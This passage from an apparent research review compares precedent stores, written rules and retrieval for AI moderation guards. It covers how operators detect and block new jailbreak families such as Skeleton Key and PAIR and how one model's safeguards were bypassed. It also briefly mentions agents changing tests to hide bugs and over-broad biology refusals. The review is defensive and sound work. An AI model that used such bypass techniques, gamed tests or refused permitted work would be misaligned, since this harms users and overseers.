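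The opposite happened in r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on rules, while binding precedents brought no significant gain, so cases helped this group only as persuasive authority. Chen and Zhang suspect that the community's leniency matters, since its moderators often let doubtful posts stand. Perhaps participants noticed this leniency across the 15 cases, whereas a vote over a few chosen precedents could still favor removal.

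The number of retrieved cases had a less consistent effect. Accuracy leveled off at three to five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten in r/Games. With only one or three cases, the results were unpredictable.

### Adding cases while the rules stay the same

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, made the missing comparison. They tested a guard with the complete rules alone, then with the same rules plus the five most similar past cases, keeping the list of possible answers the same.

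Their guards were System One models, a new type that reads ordinary text like a language model but returns a choice from a list, a probability or a score instead of writing an answer. The name refers to the fast, unreflective thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. One was Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI released in early access in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). The other was Laya, an open-source model.

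The Reddit tests used pairs of comments from the same discussion, and one comment in each pair broke a named community rule. A third test used sentences sorted under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. The guard had to name the exact rule that an item broke or answer "no rules broken". The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
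|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Reddit test set, all communities | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Precedents clearly helped Jev. In the six communities, the share of violations for which it named the right rule rose from 37.1% to 62.3%, while the share of compliant comments it cleared barely changed, from 68.3% to 67.8%. When Mazzoni and Failla repeated this test with precedents from the training data only, the gains were 11 to 13 points, so the benefit did not depend on using other test cases as precedents.

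Accuracy was still modest. Half the comments in the Reddit test set broke no rule, so a guard that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. Jev scored slightly below 50% with rules alone and slightly above it with precedents. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 55.0% on almost the same comments without seeing the surrounding discussion.

The six communities probably gained more because each had between 687 and 1,583 pairs of comments to draw on. A breakdown of the test set into 27 kinds of rule supports this, because past cases helped most when some of them concerned the same rule. Precedents raised Jev's accuracy by an average of 5.5 points in the six kinds where the retrieved cases included the broken rule more than 40% of the time, and by an average of 1.6 points in the 11 kinds where they included it less than 20% of the time. Jev received a longer version of the prompt for this breakdown.

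### Fewer possible answers

Accuracy can also rise because retrieval shortens the list of possible answers. Suppose a community has ten rules and the retrieved cases involve only two of them. If the guard can choose only those two or "no rules broken", a random guess has a one in three chance of being right, instead of one in eleven, as long as the right answer is on the list. If the comment broke one of the other eight rules, the guard cannot name it and may well clear the comment. Such mistakes lower accuracy only a little in a test where half the comments are harmless.

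Mazzoni and Failla measured this effect on the Reddit test set by removing the rules that no training case had involved. Without any precedents, Jev's accuracy rose from 48.4% to 54.7%, a larger gain than precedents had given it, but the share of violations for which it named the right rule fell from 35.3% to 24.1%. When Jev received only precedents and could choose only from their rules, its accuracy was 58.3%, but it identified just 26.5% of violations correctly. An operator who chose the version with the highest accuracy would get a guard that cleared harmless comments well but enforced the rules poorly.

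The same effect may explain why Yang and colleagues' image guard had a smaller advantage once the comparison model was also told which policy to apply.

Another test checked whether Jev relied on the names of Facebook's policies. Jev received five precedents and no policy descriptions. Each precedent carried its policy's name in one version and an arbitrary code in the other, where the same code always stood for the same policy. If Jev depended on the meaning of the names, it should have done worse with codes, but its exact-match accuracy rose slightly, from 50.9% to 52.5%. Its accuracy on the simpler question of whether a sentence broke any policy rose from 78.2% to 83.3%. But the names helped it find the right policy for violations, which it did 44.1% of the time with names and 40.7% with codes.

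Jev was therefore learning mainly from the examples. It may have done little more than copy the most common code among the five retrieved cases, and the study doesn't report how well a simple vote over those cases would have done. When an operator rewrites a policy, a guard that works equally well with meaningless codes may keep following cases decided under the old one.

### When precedents make a guard worse

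In other tests, the models had no written rules and only had to decide whether a post was harmful. On OLID, a set of 14,046 English tweets, five precedents raised Jev's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.816 but lowered Laya's from 0.800 to 0.702. Laya flagged 34.3% of the tweets as offensive without precedents and 74.3% with them, although about a third were offensive.

On a second set of posts, HateXplain, Laya flagged 97.4% of the posts when given precedents, and its AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.515, close to guessing. Its F1 still rose from 0.573 to 0.593, because a guard that flags nearly everything misses very little. An operator who looked only at F1 would have concluded that the precedents helped. Precedents did help both models on posts from the social network Bluesky, where Jev's AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.936 and Laya's from 0.521 to 0.661. An operator therefore has to test precedents on the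 model and content they will be used with.

Precedents can also help a guard recognise which decisions need a human reviewer. Jev gives each choice a confidence value from 0 to 1, which AI Engineer describes as a summary of how concentrated its probabilities are. In the six Reddit communities, Jev with rules alone had a confidence of at least 0.8 in 34.4% of its decisions, and 70.8% of those were right. With precedents, it reached that level in 46.6% of decisions, and 81.2% of those were right. (These figures also come from the version with the longer prompt.)

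The same threshold gave very different results on other data. With precedents, 71.9% of Jev's decisions on Bluesky posts reached a confidence of 0.8, and 94.3% of those were right. On the full Reddit test set, 41.0% reached it, and only 67.6% of those were right. If the operator had set the threshold on Bluesky posts and then used it on Reddit, about a third of the automated decisions would have been wrong. Laya's confidence was of little use, since only 2% of its decisions in the six communities reached 0.8, and half of those were wrong.

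### A detailed policy against past decisions

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares written policy with past decisions more directly. The researchers collected 4,000 Bluesky posts and judged each one themselves under the platform's label definitions. They then gave models either a detailed policy or short definitions with examples of Bluesky's own decisions, ten for each of nine kinds of violation plus ten safe posts.

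The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did equally well with the policy or the examples. Its F1 scores on 1,000 randomly chosen posts were 0.60 and 0.59, a negligible difference because only 27 of the posts were violations. But the examples contained many images, so using them multiplied the cost by 2.7 for Gemini and by 32 for GPT-5.6.

Detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25% compared with brief ones and roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. Some of the gains that Chen and Zhang found might therefore have disappeared if the participants had received more detailed rules.

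The choice of examples also mattered, and typical examples of each violation worked best. When the researchers instead used the violations most similar to each new post, the average false positive rate across ten models rose from 13.6% to 28.7%. Yet similar cases had helped Jev on posts from the same collection.

The likely reason is the mix of retrieved cases. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five closest posts whatever their labels, so a harmless post could retrieve mostly harmless ones. Majumdar and colleagues retrieved ten posts for each kind of violation, and their safe examples came from organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. A harmless post with some swearing would then be compared with many rude posts and few harmless ones in the same style, which is consistent with false flags for rudeness more than doubling.

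### Decisions that gain from cases

The experiments suggest that past cases help most when a rule's wording is vague, the community applies it by an unwritten standard, and the store contains similar decisions under the same rule. Cases add less when the policy is detailed or the rule is easy to check, such as a limit on title length.

Moderation logs show a similar division. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, all taken before December 2022. Moderators disagreed with each other, or with their bots, in about one in seven cases. Trolling, harassment and hate speech were more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones, while rules on format and links seldom caused disputes.

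Llama 70B, which was given each community's written rules, also did worse on disputed cases. Its average F1 was 0.61 on decisions that human moderators had not disputed and about 0.51 on those where they had overruled each other. But precedents may not help much in these cases either, because similar disputes may have ended differently. If the nearest cases conflict, retrieving more of them won't settle the question, so the operator needs a decision from someone with the authority to make it.

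Rules and cases also work together. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 people without programming experience built personal moderation filters by labelling examples, writing rules or instructing a language model. Instructing a model worked best, and some participants improved their instructions by adding examples. Two years later, Jev found the right rule for more violations on the Reddit test set with both the full rules and precedents than with either alone.

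An operator could therefore start with a detailed policy and add cases where people interpret it differently. The rule against helping to make dangerous substances would stay, with the cleaning question attached as an example of an allowed request. This also requires far fewer cases than a store that must cover every kind of request.

### Bias in past decisions

The most serious objection to precedent is that it carries old prejudices into new decisions. If moderators used to remove angry posts by one ethnic group more often than similar posts by another, a guard that follows their decisions will do the same, and it will be able to cite many of those decisions as justification.

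Past decisions contain errors that could have this effect. In the disputed cases that Alipour and colleagues studied, 95% of the bots' first actions were removals, and people usually restored the comments. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics had matched the letters "tren". If nobody reviews such a removal, it looks like any other decision in the log. An operator who copies the log into a precedent store would then teach the guard to treat similar comments as violations.

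Most of the experiments can't detect whether a guard is reproducing prejudice in past decisions, because they count agreement with those decisions as accuracy. In the Reddit part of Chen and Zhang's study, a guard that reproduced a community's prejudice would score higher than one that applied the published rules fairly. Some of the gain from using past cases could come from reproducing prejudice, but the results don't show how much.

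Majumdar and colleagues' test is less exposed to the problem. The examples were Bluesky's decisions, but the researchers decided the correct answers themselves, and they judged 16% of the posts Bluesky had flagged to be harmless. In this test, cases did not improve on a detailed policy. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to bias, and Majumdar and colleagues left the effect of biased examples for future work.

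Avoiding precedents doesn't remove the bias. A fine-tuned classifier learns from the same kind of decisions, and its bias is harder to see. A person or a model must still interpret a written policy, and either may be prejudiced. With a precedent store, an auditor can compare the decisions on posts about two groups and correct the records that treat them differently. Mazzoni and Failla note that knowing where a precedent came from makes the risk of bias visible but doesn't eliminate it.

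The auditor also has to compare many records. Each removal may have a plausible reason, and the bias appears only when the auditor finds that similar posts about another group stayed up. A useful check is to change only the group mentioned in a stored case and see whether the guard's decision changes. If it does, the auditor needs a rule to judge whether the difference is justified, because the past decisions are themselves being audited.

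## Blocking new jailbreaks from a few examples

When a jailbreak succeeds, the policy usually already forbids the answer, but the attacker has disguised the request so that the guard doesn't detect it. An example of the disguise would help more than a clearer rule. The operator often has only a few examples, and needs the guard to block other requests that use the same trick.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, turned this into a general strategy. They argued that developers should watch for successful attacks and block each new type soon after it appears, rather than relying only on finding an unbreakable defence. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

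### The rapid-response loop

A rapid response has six steps:

1. Notice that an attack has succeeded.
2. Confirm that the answer was harmful and decide how urgent the problem is.
3. Generate variants of the attack, so that the guard learns the trick and not just one prompt.
4. Update the guard, either by retraining it or by adding cases to its store.
5. Check that the updated guard doesn't refuse too many harmless requests.
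6. Deploy the update.

A precedent store mainly shortens the fourth step, because adding a record only requires labeling and embedding it. The saving can be small. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours. Putting it into production can then take days.

A store may also shorten that last delay. But a new record can block harmless requests just as a new classifier can, so the fifth step should take as long as before.

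The store does little to speed up detection. If an attack circulates for ten days before the operator notices it, and retraining and releasing a classifier takes another two, the attack works for twelve days. Adding precedents within an hour instead of retraining would cut this to about ten days. Noticing the attack after one day would cut it to three, even with retraining.

### Noticing and confirming an attack

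Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, though not always in time to stop it. The assumption is realistic because a later check can be slower and more thorough. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on past conversations to find harmful answers. It also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field, and hires companies to watch forums and black markets for such jailbreaks. OpenAI has a similar reward programme for biology and doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

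A developer can check past conversations for a new jailbreak only if it has kept them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it retain their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this policy hurts its relations with customers, but defends it as a way to study and stop jailbreaks.

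A precedent store can also collect new attacks automatically. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that compares each prompt with the three most similar jailbreaks in its store. A second check compares the chatbot's answer with answers that earlier jailbreaks produced. If a prompt passes the first check but its answer fails the second, the prompt becomes a candidate for the store. The guard started with no stored cases and detected 3.3% of attacks. After an average of 90 attack prompts, it detected 80%.

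This loop learns only from attacks that the second check catches, so an attack that passes both checks never enters the store, however often people use it. Because no person reviews the new records, an attacker might also be able to plant misleading ones.

The security company Sangfor relies largely on people to detect new jailbreaks. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, explain that jailbreaks vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable. The company's security team collects new jailbreaks from customers' reports, internal tests, research papers and online forums.

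For new kinds of harmful content, the company adds an automatic signal. It finds the 10 training examples nearest to each conversation and calculates:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 examples

The system keeps a conversation if it is more novel than 99% of the training examples, where each example's novelty is measured against the other examples. It then groups similar conversations and sends any group of at least 30 to a person, who decides whether the group shows a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise.

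An operator could run the same calculation on a precedent store to find subjects that its cases don't cover. It would work less well for jailbreaks, because a well-disguised harmful request can be close to harmless ones. Ming and colleagues similarly criticise *AdaptiveGuard*, a 2025 system that updates itself when an input looks unfamiliar, because harmful content that looks like ordinary traffic may never trigger an update.

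After someone reports an attack, the operator has to decide how serious it is. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it requires and how easily others can find it. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the score is zero regardless of the other factors.

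Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) bases the speed of the response on this scale. For the most severe attacks, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. A precedent store could keep each attack's score in the case record, so that a later reviewer can see why the operator accepted more false refusals for one attack than for another.

### Five defences on RapidResponseBench

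Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench to compare ways of updating a guard. It covers six families of attack: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Each defence received a few successful examples from each family and was then tested on new attacks of the same type and unseen altered versions. The training and test attacks asked for different harmful things, so a defence couldn't succeed by matching a request's subject to the examples.

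Before updating the defences, the researchers had a language model write variants of the examples. It received one successful jailbreak, summarised the strategy, and applied that strategy to a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts per family. The five defences used the results in different ways:

| Defence | Use of the examples and variants | Performance on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
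| Fine-tuned guard | Retrain Llama Guard 2 on them and on harmless queries | Best overall, with a small decline |
| Similar examples in the prompt | Show Llama Guard 2 the five closest attacks | Smaller decline than the classifier on embeddings |
| Classifier on embeddings | Fit a simple statistical model that separates attacks from harmless queries | Large decline |
| Text patterns | Have a language model write search patterns that match the attacks | Large decline |
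| Protective suffix | Add text to the user's prompt that counters similar attacks | Sometimes better than on seen types |

Fine-tuning was the best method. With one example per family, it reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the jailbreak types in those examples and more than 15-fold on altered ones, averaged over three chatbots. Those chatbots are now old, so the ranking of the methods is more informative today than the exact figures.

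The defence that puts five similar examples in the prompt is a retrieval-augmented classifier. The classifier on embeddings is less closely related to kNN. It uses the same kind of similarity information but fits one boundary to all the examples at once, so no particular case decides the result or can be cited to justify it.

Both methods reduced attack success, though less than fine-tuning did. They used the same small embedding model, but the method in which a language model read the examples handled altered attacks better. This is probably because a language model can recognise a familiar trick in new wording, while a classifier on embeddings depends on where the new wording falls in the embedding space.

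*GuardrailAgent* has a similar weakness with varied attacks, even though it also uses summaries of known strategies and checks the chatbot's answers. It detected every attack in two families that reuse fixed templates, but only 70% to 77% of PAIR attacks, depending on the chatbot. Llama Guard 4, the strongest guard it was compared with, detected 49% to 67% of PAIR attacks.

The benchmark may understate what a precedent store can do. The examples shown to the guard were all attacks, whereas the fine-tuned guard trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless queries. A store that also contained allowed cases might have helped the guard distinguish attacks from harmless queries.

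### Harmless queries and generated variants

All five defences refused more harmless queries after the update, though Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable. The fine-tuned guard's refusals rose least, partly because the researchers adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. The guard had also trained on queries from WildChat, the collection the test queries came from.

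These queries were an easy test. Automatic filters had already removed inappropriate content from them, so few were likely to resemble the cleaning question. An operator who adds a precedent against a new jailbreak should test it on harmless requests that share the attack's subject or form, because those are the ones it is most likely to block.

The variants accounted for much of fine-tuning's success. A guard fine-tuned only on repeated copies of the original examples had an average attack success rate of 12% across seen and altered attacks, compared with about 1.3% for one trained on the full set of variants. The variants also roughly halved the attack success rate for the embedding-based classifier. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped the fine-tuned guard but made little difference to the other defences.

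Adding 1,000 variants to a precedent store is riskier than training on them. They can crowd out other cases, and Lu and colleagues found that near-duplicates greatly reduced CaseLaw's accuracy. Nobody has judged the variants individually, and some are wrong. One variant of a request for a weapon asked instead for a device that would warn a community of an emergency. A mistake like this may matter little among thousands of training examples, but in a store it can become the nearest precedent for a harmless question.

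An operator could reduce this risk by storing a smaller, varied sample of the variants and linking each one to the confirmed attack it came from. An auditor who opened a variant would then see that a model wrote it and could check the original decision. If the operator withdrew that decision, this would also remove the variants.

### How many examples retrieval needs

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to avoid repeated fine-tuning, which can be expensive and can make a model lose earlier abilities. The system stores harmful requests together with refusals. For each new request, it retrieves the four most similar entries and adds them to the chatbot's prompt as examples of requests to refuse. The chatbot then decides whether to refuse, without a separate guard.

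The store starts with 50,000 undisguised harmful requests. After identifying a new attack, the operator applies it to a sample of harmful requests and adds the resulting prompts to the store with suitable refusals. A model can write the refusals, but people need to check some of them.

In a preliminary experiment, including four examples of the right attack in the prompt reduced the average attack success rate to below 10%. Retrieval accuracy in identifying the attack type approached 100% with only 8 to 16 examples of ReNeLLM or Skeleton Key in a store of up to 50,000 entries. Accuracy was lower for an attack that uses translation, because the store already contained other multilingual prompts.

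In the main test, the researchers added 100 examples of each attack. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three small open models.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed examples in every prompt | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

The Skeleton Key result shows a limit of relying on the chatbot to follow precedents. The search found the right type of attack almost every time, but a fifth of the attacks still succeeded. Against one of the models, Qwen2.5, 32.6% succeeded, compared with 42.9% without any defence. This is another reason to apply binding precedents by a fixed rule.

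The test was easier than RapidResponseBench in one respect, because the new attacks were of the same types as the stored ones and had not been deliberately altered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle with attacks unlike any in the store. Retrieval beat fixed examples, but they did not compare it with a fine-tuned guard on the same attacks, so their results don't show whether it beats retraining.

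The effect on harmless requests is also uncertain. Average scores on tests of programming, mathematics and general knowledge changed little, but a chatbot has no reason to refuse such questions. Because every stored example is a refusal, the chatbot would see the cleaning question alongside four refusals and no allowed case. Retrieval also increased the processing time for one of the tests from 49 to 81 seconds.

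### Rapid response in use

Google enforces its advertising policies with a language model that classifies ads using retrieved examples and added reasoning, as described in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Google can enforce a policy against a new pattern of violations within a few days. Li, Xiao and colleagues report that the system handles both known and unfamiliar violations better than traditional models, including those that compare new items directly with stored ones. TikTok's seed videos allow a similarly fast response to new trends.

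The companies that have published details mostly retrain their guards to block new jailbreaks. At Sangfor, responding to a new threat used to take 40 to 90 hours of work, and the team could handle only three or four a month. An automated process now takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human work. In the two months after it was introduced in April 2026, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without human help beyond confirming them.

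The process starts with at least 30 examples of a confirmed threat. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new harmful subject, such as the promotion of gambling, all the harmless examples concern the same subject, such as content that discourages gambling. The guard therefore has to learn the difference in purpose instead of blocking the whole topic. Operators of precedent stores could do the same by adding an allowed case on the same subject with each new refusal.

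Ming and colleagues prefer retraining because stores of past attacks "generalize weakly" to variants. The embedding-based classifier's poor results support this criticism, but it applies less to a language model that reads the stored cases. Retrieval may also work better for advertising and video trends than for jailbreaks, because many violations in those areas are near-copies of each other, whereas people who write jailbreaks keep changing them to get past the guard.

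According to Anthropic's May 2025 report, adjusting its classifiers to a new jailbreak usually takes one to ten days, though more fundamental flaws can take weeks or months. The company tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had asked to attack an earlier guard. It sorted the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variants of the first half, and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

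Splitting the prompts by date imitates real use better than a random split would, but the later attackers were still trying to defeat the old guard and had no chance to adapt to the new one. The update also raised the share of false flags on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model, trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The time taken to restore access includes the government's review, so it doesn't measure how fast the company can update a guard.

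The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Yet Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, programmers face more false refusals for little extra security. A severity scale should help prevent such outcomes.

OpenAI has published less about how quickly it blocks new jailbreaks. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings with the UK AI Security Institute, which submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's biology safeguards. OpenAI dealt with some by training its classifiers and with others by changing the product or how it enforced its policies. More precedents wouldn't have fixed a product that let content bypass moderation altogether.

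The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but they were partly conventional software flaws, so this isn't a measure of how quickly a guard can respond to a new jailbreak either.

Secrecy limits how far outsiders can inspect these updates. The public version of Anthropic's report omits information that could help attackers. A precedent store would face the same problem, because the case behind a refusal might be a working jailbreak. The operator could show the case to an authorised auditor but would have to give the user a summary.

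### When a late response is good enough

An operator can learn from an attack only after somebody has succeeded with it, however fast the update. Generalisation reduces this problem, since the fine-tuned guard in RapidResponseBench also blocked most altered attacks. Anthropic expects defending against one type of jailbreak to help against some others. But the first person to use a new kind of attack may still get an answer.

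The delay matters less when the harm comes from many small violations. One spam message or prohibited ad does limited damage, so blocking the next ten thousand prevents most of the harm. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response works better if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users. It also helps if attackers try a jailbreak on minor requests before dangerous ones, which gives the operator time to react.

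Anthropic applies this reasoning even to chemical and biological weapons. It assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it expects highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that person would have access on at most 6 to 12 days.

The argument depends on people needing help throughout the project. Someone who asked all the important questions in one day could save the answers and continue alone. Anthropic recognises this possibility but considers it less likely, and leaves it out of its main analysis. The assumption also weakens as models get better at producing a complete plan in one session.

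Rapid response is inadequate when a single successful attack can cause serious, irreversible harm. Improving the guard the next day does not help a person in crisis who has already obtained instructions for suicide, or a user whose computer an attacker has already taken over through an AI agent. In such cases, the operator has to block doubtful requests before anyone has shown that they are dangerous.

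Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so many ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results went to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these diversions by about 85%, after several weeks of rewriting the rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier.

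## Learning from reported errors: single cases or general rules

Operators learn of many of a guard's errors one at a time, when a user reports a wrong decision. Suppose someone complains that the guard refused the cleaning question, and the operator agrees that it should have been allowed. The operator can store the question as an allowed case, which helps the next person who asks something similar. Or the operator can write a rule, such as "Allow questions about dangerous combinations if the person wants to avoid them". The rule also covers a question about which medicines not to take together, which a similarity search might never connect with the question about bleach.

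One report doesn't show how broad the rule should be. "Allow questions about household chemicals" fits the report equally well, but it would let through the request about the neighbour.

### Drawing a rule from one case

Courts take several cases to settle how broad a rule should be. The first court states a rule that explains its decision, and later courts narrow it by distinguishing their cases from the first. A rule that starts too broad can therefore be corrected, provided that somebody brings a case that exposes the problem.

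A guard has more reason to be careful with general rules, because it may apply a new rule to thousands of requests before anyone complains, and nobody argues the other side when a user reports an error. But general rules can prevent many repeat errors. In *AIR* (2026), a system wrote safety rules after AI agents caused incidents and refined them over three rounds of tasks with the same kinds of risk. Incidents fell sharply, and the set of rules stopped growing after the second round.

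A rule can also allow for exceptions from the start. *AgentGuard* (2026) draws rules from the mistakes of AI coding agents, and each rule has an "Unless" field. One rule forbids changing a test to hide a bug, unless the task is to correct the test. When two rules prescribe different responses to what looks like the same action, the system keeps them separate or narrows their conditions.

### How LiSA turns reports into rules

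Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a system from Google that starts with broad rules, adds narrower ones where cases conflict, and holds back rules with little evidence. The guard is an ordinary language model that never changes. The system works in four steps:

1. At the end of each day, a stronger language model reads the errors that users reported, along with the correct decisions. It writes up to three broad rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing something.
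2. A program groups similar broad rules from all the days so far. It keeps the most typical rule in each group, word for word, and adds up the evidence for and against it.
3. The program also groups similar reported cases. If a group contains both allowed and refused cases, the program writes a local rule for each side that names the details in which they differ.
4. For each new request, the guard retrieves up to two local rules and up to two broad rules that pass a confidence test. It checks whether each one applies and then decides. If it finds no usable rule, it decides as it would have without the system.

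In one example, the cases were about telling others that a friend had attended a lecture. The local rules favoured allowing this for public lectures and interfaith events, and refusing it for meetings of fringe groups with radical beliefs.

Local rules serve much the same purpose as distinguishing a precedent, but they are less strict, because LiSA puts the broad rule and the exception in the same prompt and the model chooses between them.

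### The confidence test

A rule that has been right once and a rule that has been right ten times both have perfect records, but the second deserves more trust. LiSA therefore estimates how low a rule's true accuracy could plausibly be. Let s be the number of confirmations and c the number of contradictions. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, the Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + c gives the probability of each accuracy after this evidence. The confidence score is a low quantile of that distribution:

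confidence = Q<sub>δ</sub>(Beta(1 + s, 1 + c))

Q<sub>δ</sub> is the value that the true accuracy falls below with probability δ. Without contradictions, the formula simplifies to δ<sup>1/(s + 1)</sup>. At the 10% quantile, one confirmation gives 0.1<sup>1/2</sup>, or about 0.32, and ten give 0.1<sup>1/11</sup>, or about 0.81. Adding one contradiction to the ten confirmations lowers the score to about 0.71.

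Kim and colleagues use the stricter 5% quantile and require a score of at least 0.55. A rule needs about five confirmations to pass with no contradictions, seven with one and nine with two. An operator can set different thresholds for rules that allow and rules that refuse.

The score depends on accurate counts, but LiSA can overcount a new rule's confirmations because it includes every report from that day with the same correct decision, whatever its subject. Suppose users report five wrong refusals in one day, the cleaning question and four others, each on a different subject. A rule drawn from the cleaning question then starts with five confirmations and passes immediately, although only one report supports it.

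Merging rules adds their counts, so the same report can count more than once. One published rule had 170 confirmations and 2 contradictions, even though the longest simulation had only 500 requests and produced reports only for errors. Repeated counting probably explains the high total. For the threshold to reflect the number of separate reports, an operator should count each report that falls under the rule only once.

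### Cases and rules when reports are wrong

Kim and colleagues simulated deployments with two sets of privacy decisions, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, and with AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents. The guard received 50 or 60 requests a day for five to ten days. After each day, it learned the correct decision for every request it had got wrong. The researchers then tested it on separate requests it never learned from.

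The researchers compared LiSA with simplified versions of three earlier systems. Synapse stored the corrected cases and retrieved similar ones. ReasoningBank turned errors into broad rules, without local rules or a confidence test. AGrail kept a checklist of things to look for. They flipped some labels at random to imitate mistaken reports. The table gives F1 on the last day, averaged over the two possible decisions and the three test sets.

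| System | What it learned | Correct reports | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged guard | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | Checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | Cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | Broad rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | Broad and local rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With correct reports, broad rules clearly beat stored cases, because each rule helps with more requests than the case it came from. With a fifth of the labels flipped, that advantage disappeared. The score of ReasoningBank, which uses rules, fell by 0.079, while that of Synapse, which uses cases, fell by only 0.028. The remaining difference of 0.006 is too small to show that cases are better.

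This is probably because a mistaken rule affects more questions than a mistaken case. Suppose a flipped report marks the cleaning question as rightly refused. If the operator stores the report as a case, it affects only similar questions, and other retrieved cases may contradict it. If a model turns the report into the rule "Refuse questions about which substances react dangerously", the guard may also start refusing questions about pool chemicals, batteries and medicines.

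LiSA's score fell by 0.045, more than Synapse's, but from a much higher starting point. It kept 69% of its improvement over the unchanged guard, compared with 62% for Synapse and 33% for ReasoningBank.

In ablations with correct reports, removing the local rules lowered F1 from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the confidence test lowered it only to 0.959. The confidence test mattered far more when 20% of labels were flipped. Without it, F1 was 0.854, no better than ReasoningBank. F1 was 0.883 with a test that used the plain share of confirmations and 0.917 with the test that used the Beta score.

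Local rules therefore offer little protection against false reports. A single flipped label can create a pair of local rules, because a group needs only one case on each side and these rules don't have to pass the confidence test. However, LiSA shows the model how many cases support each rule, so the model can give less weight to rules with little support.

LiSA's prompt also includes similar past cases, and no ablation removed them. The results therefore support combining cases with tested rules more than they support replacing cases with rules.

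The quality of the rules depends on the model that writes them. When Kim and colleagues had the small guard model write the rules instead of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 fell from 0.962 to 0.915. Gemini used about 2,700 tokens per reported error, which is little if the resulting rule helps with many later decisions.

In other tasks, cases can work better than rules even when feedback is accurate. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested AI agents on household, shopping and science tasks. Averaged over the three kinds of task and three models, agents that retrieved records of past attempts succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for agents that retrieved rules drawn from such records. Agents given both succeeded 49.3% of the time. Rules may have helped more in the guard experiment because a corrected safety label gives no reason, whereas a full record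 shows an agent what to do step by step.

The best system in that comparison, at 59.9%, kept only the records. When guidance seemed useful, it wrote some for the current task and then discarded it. A guard could likewise use retrieved precedents to write a general rule for a single decision, then discard the rule.

### What simulated reports leave out

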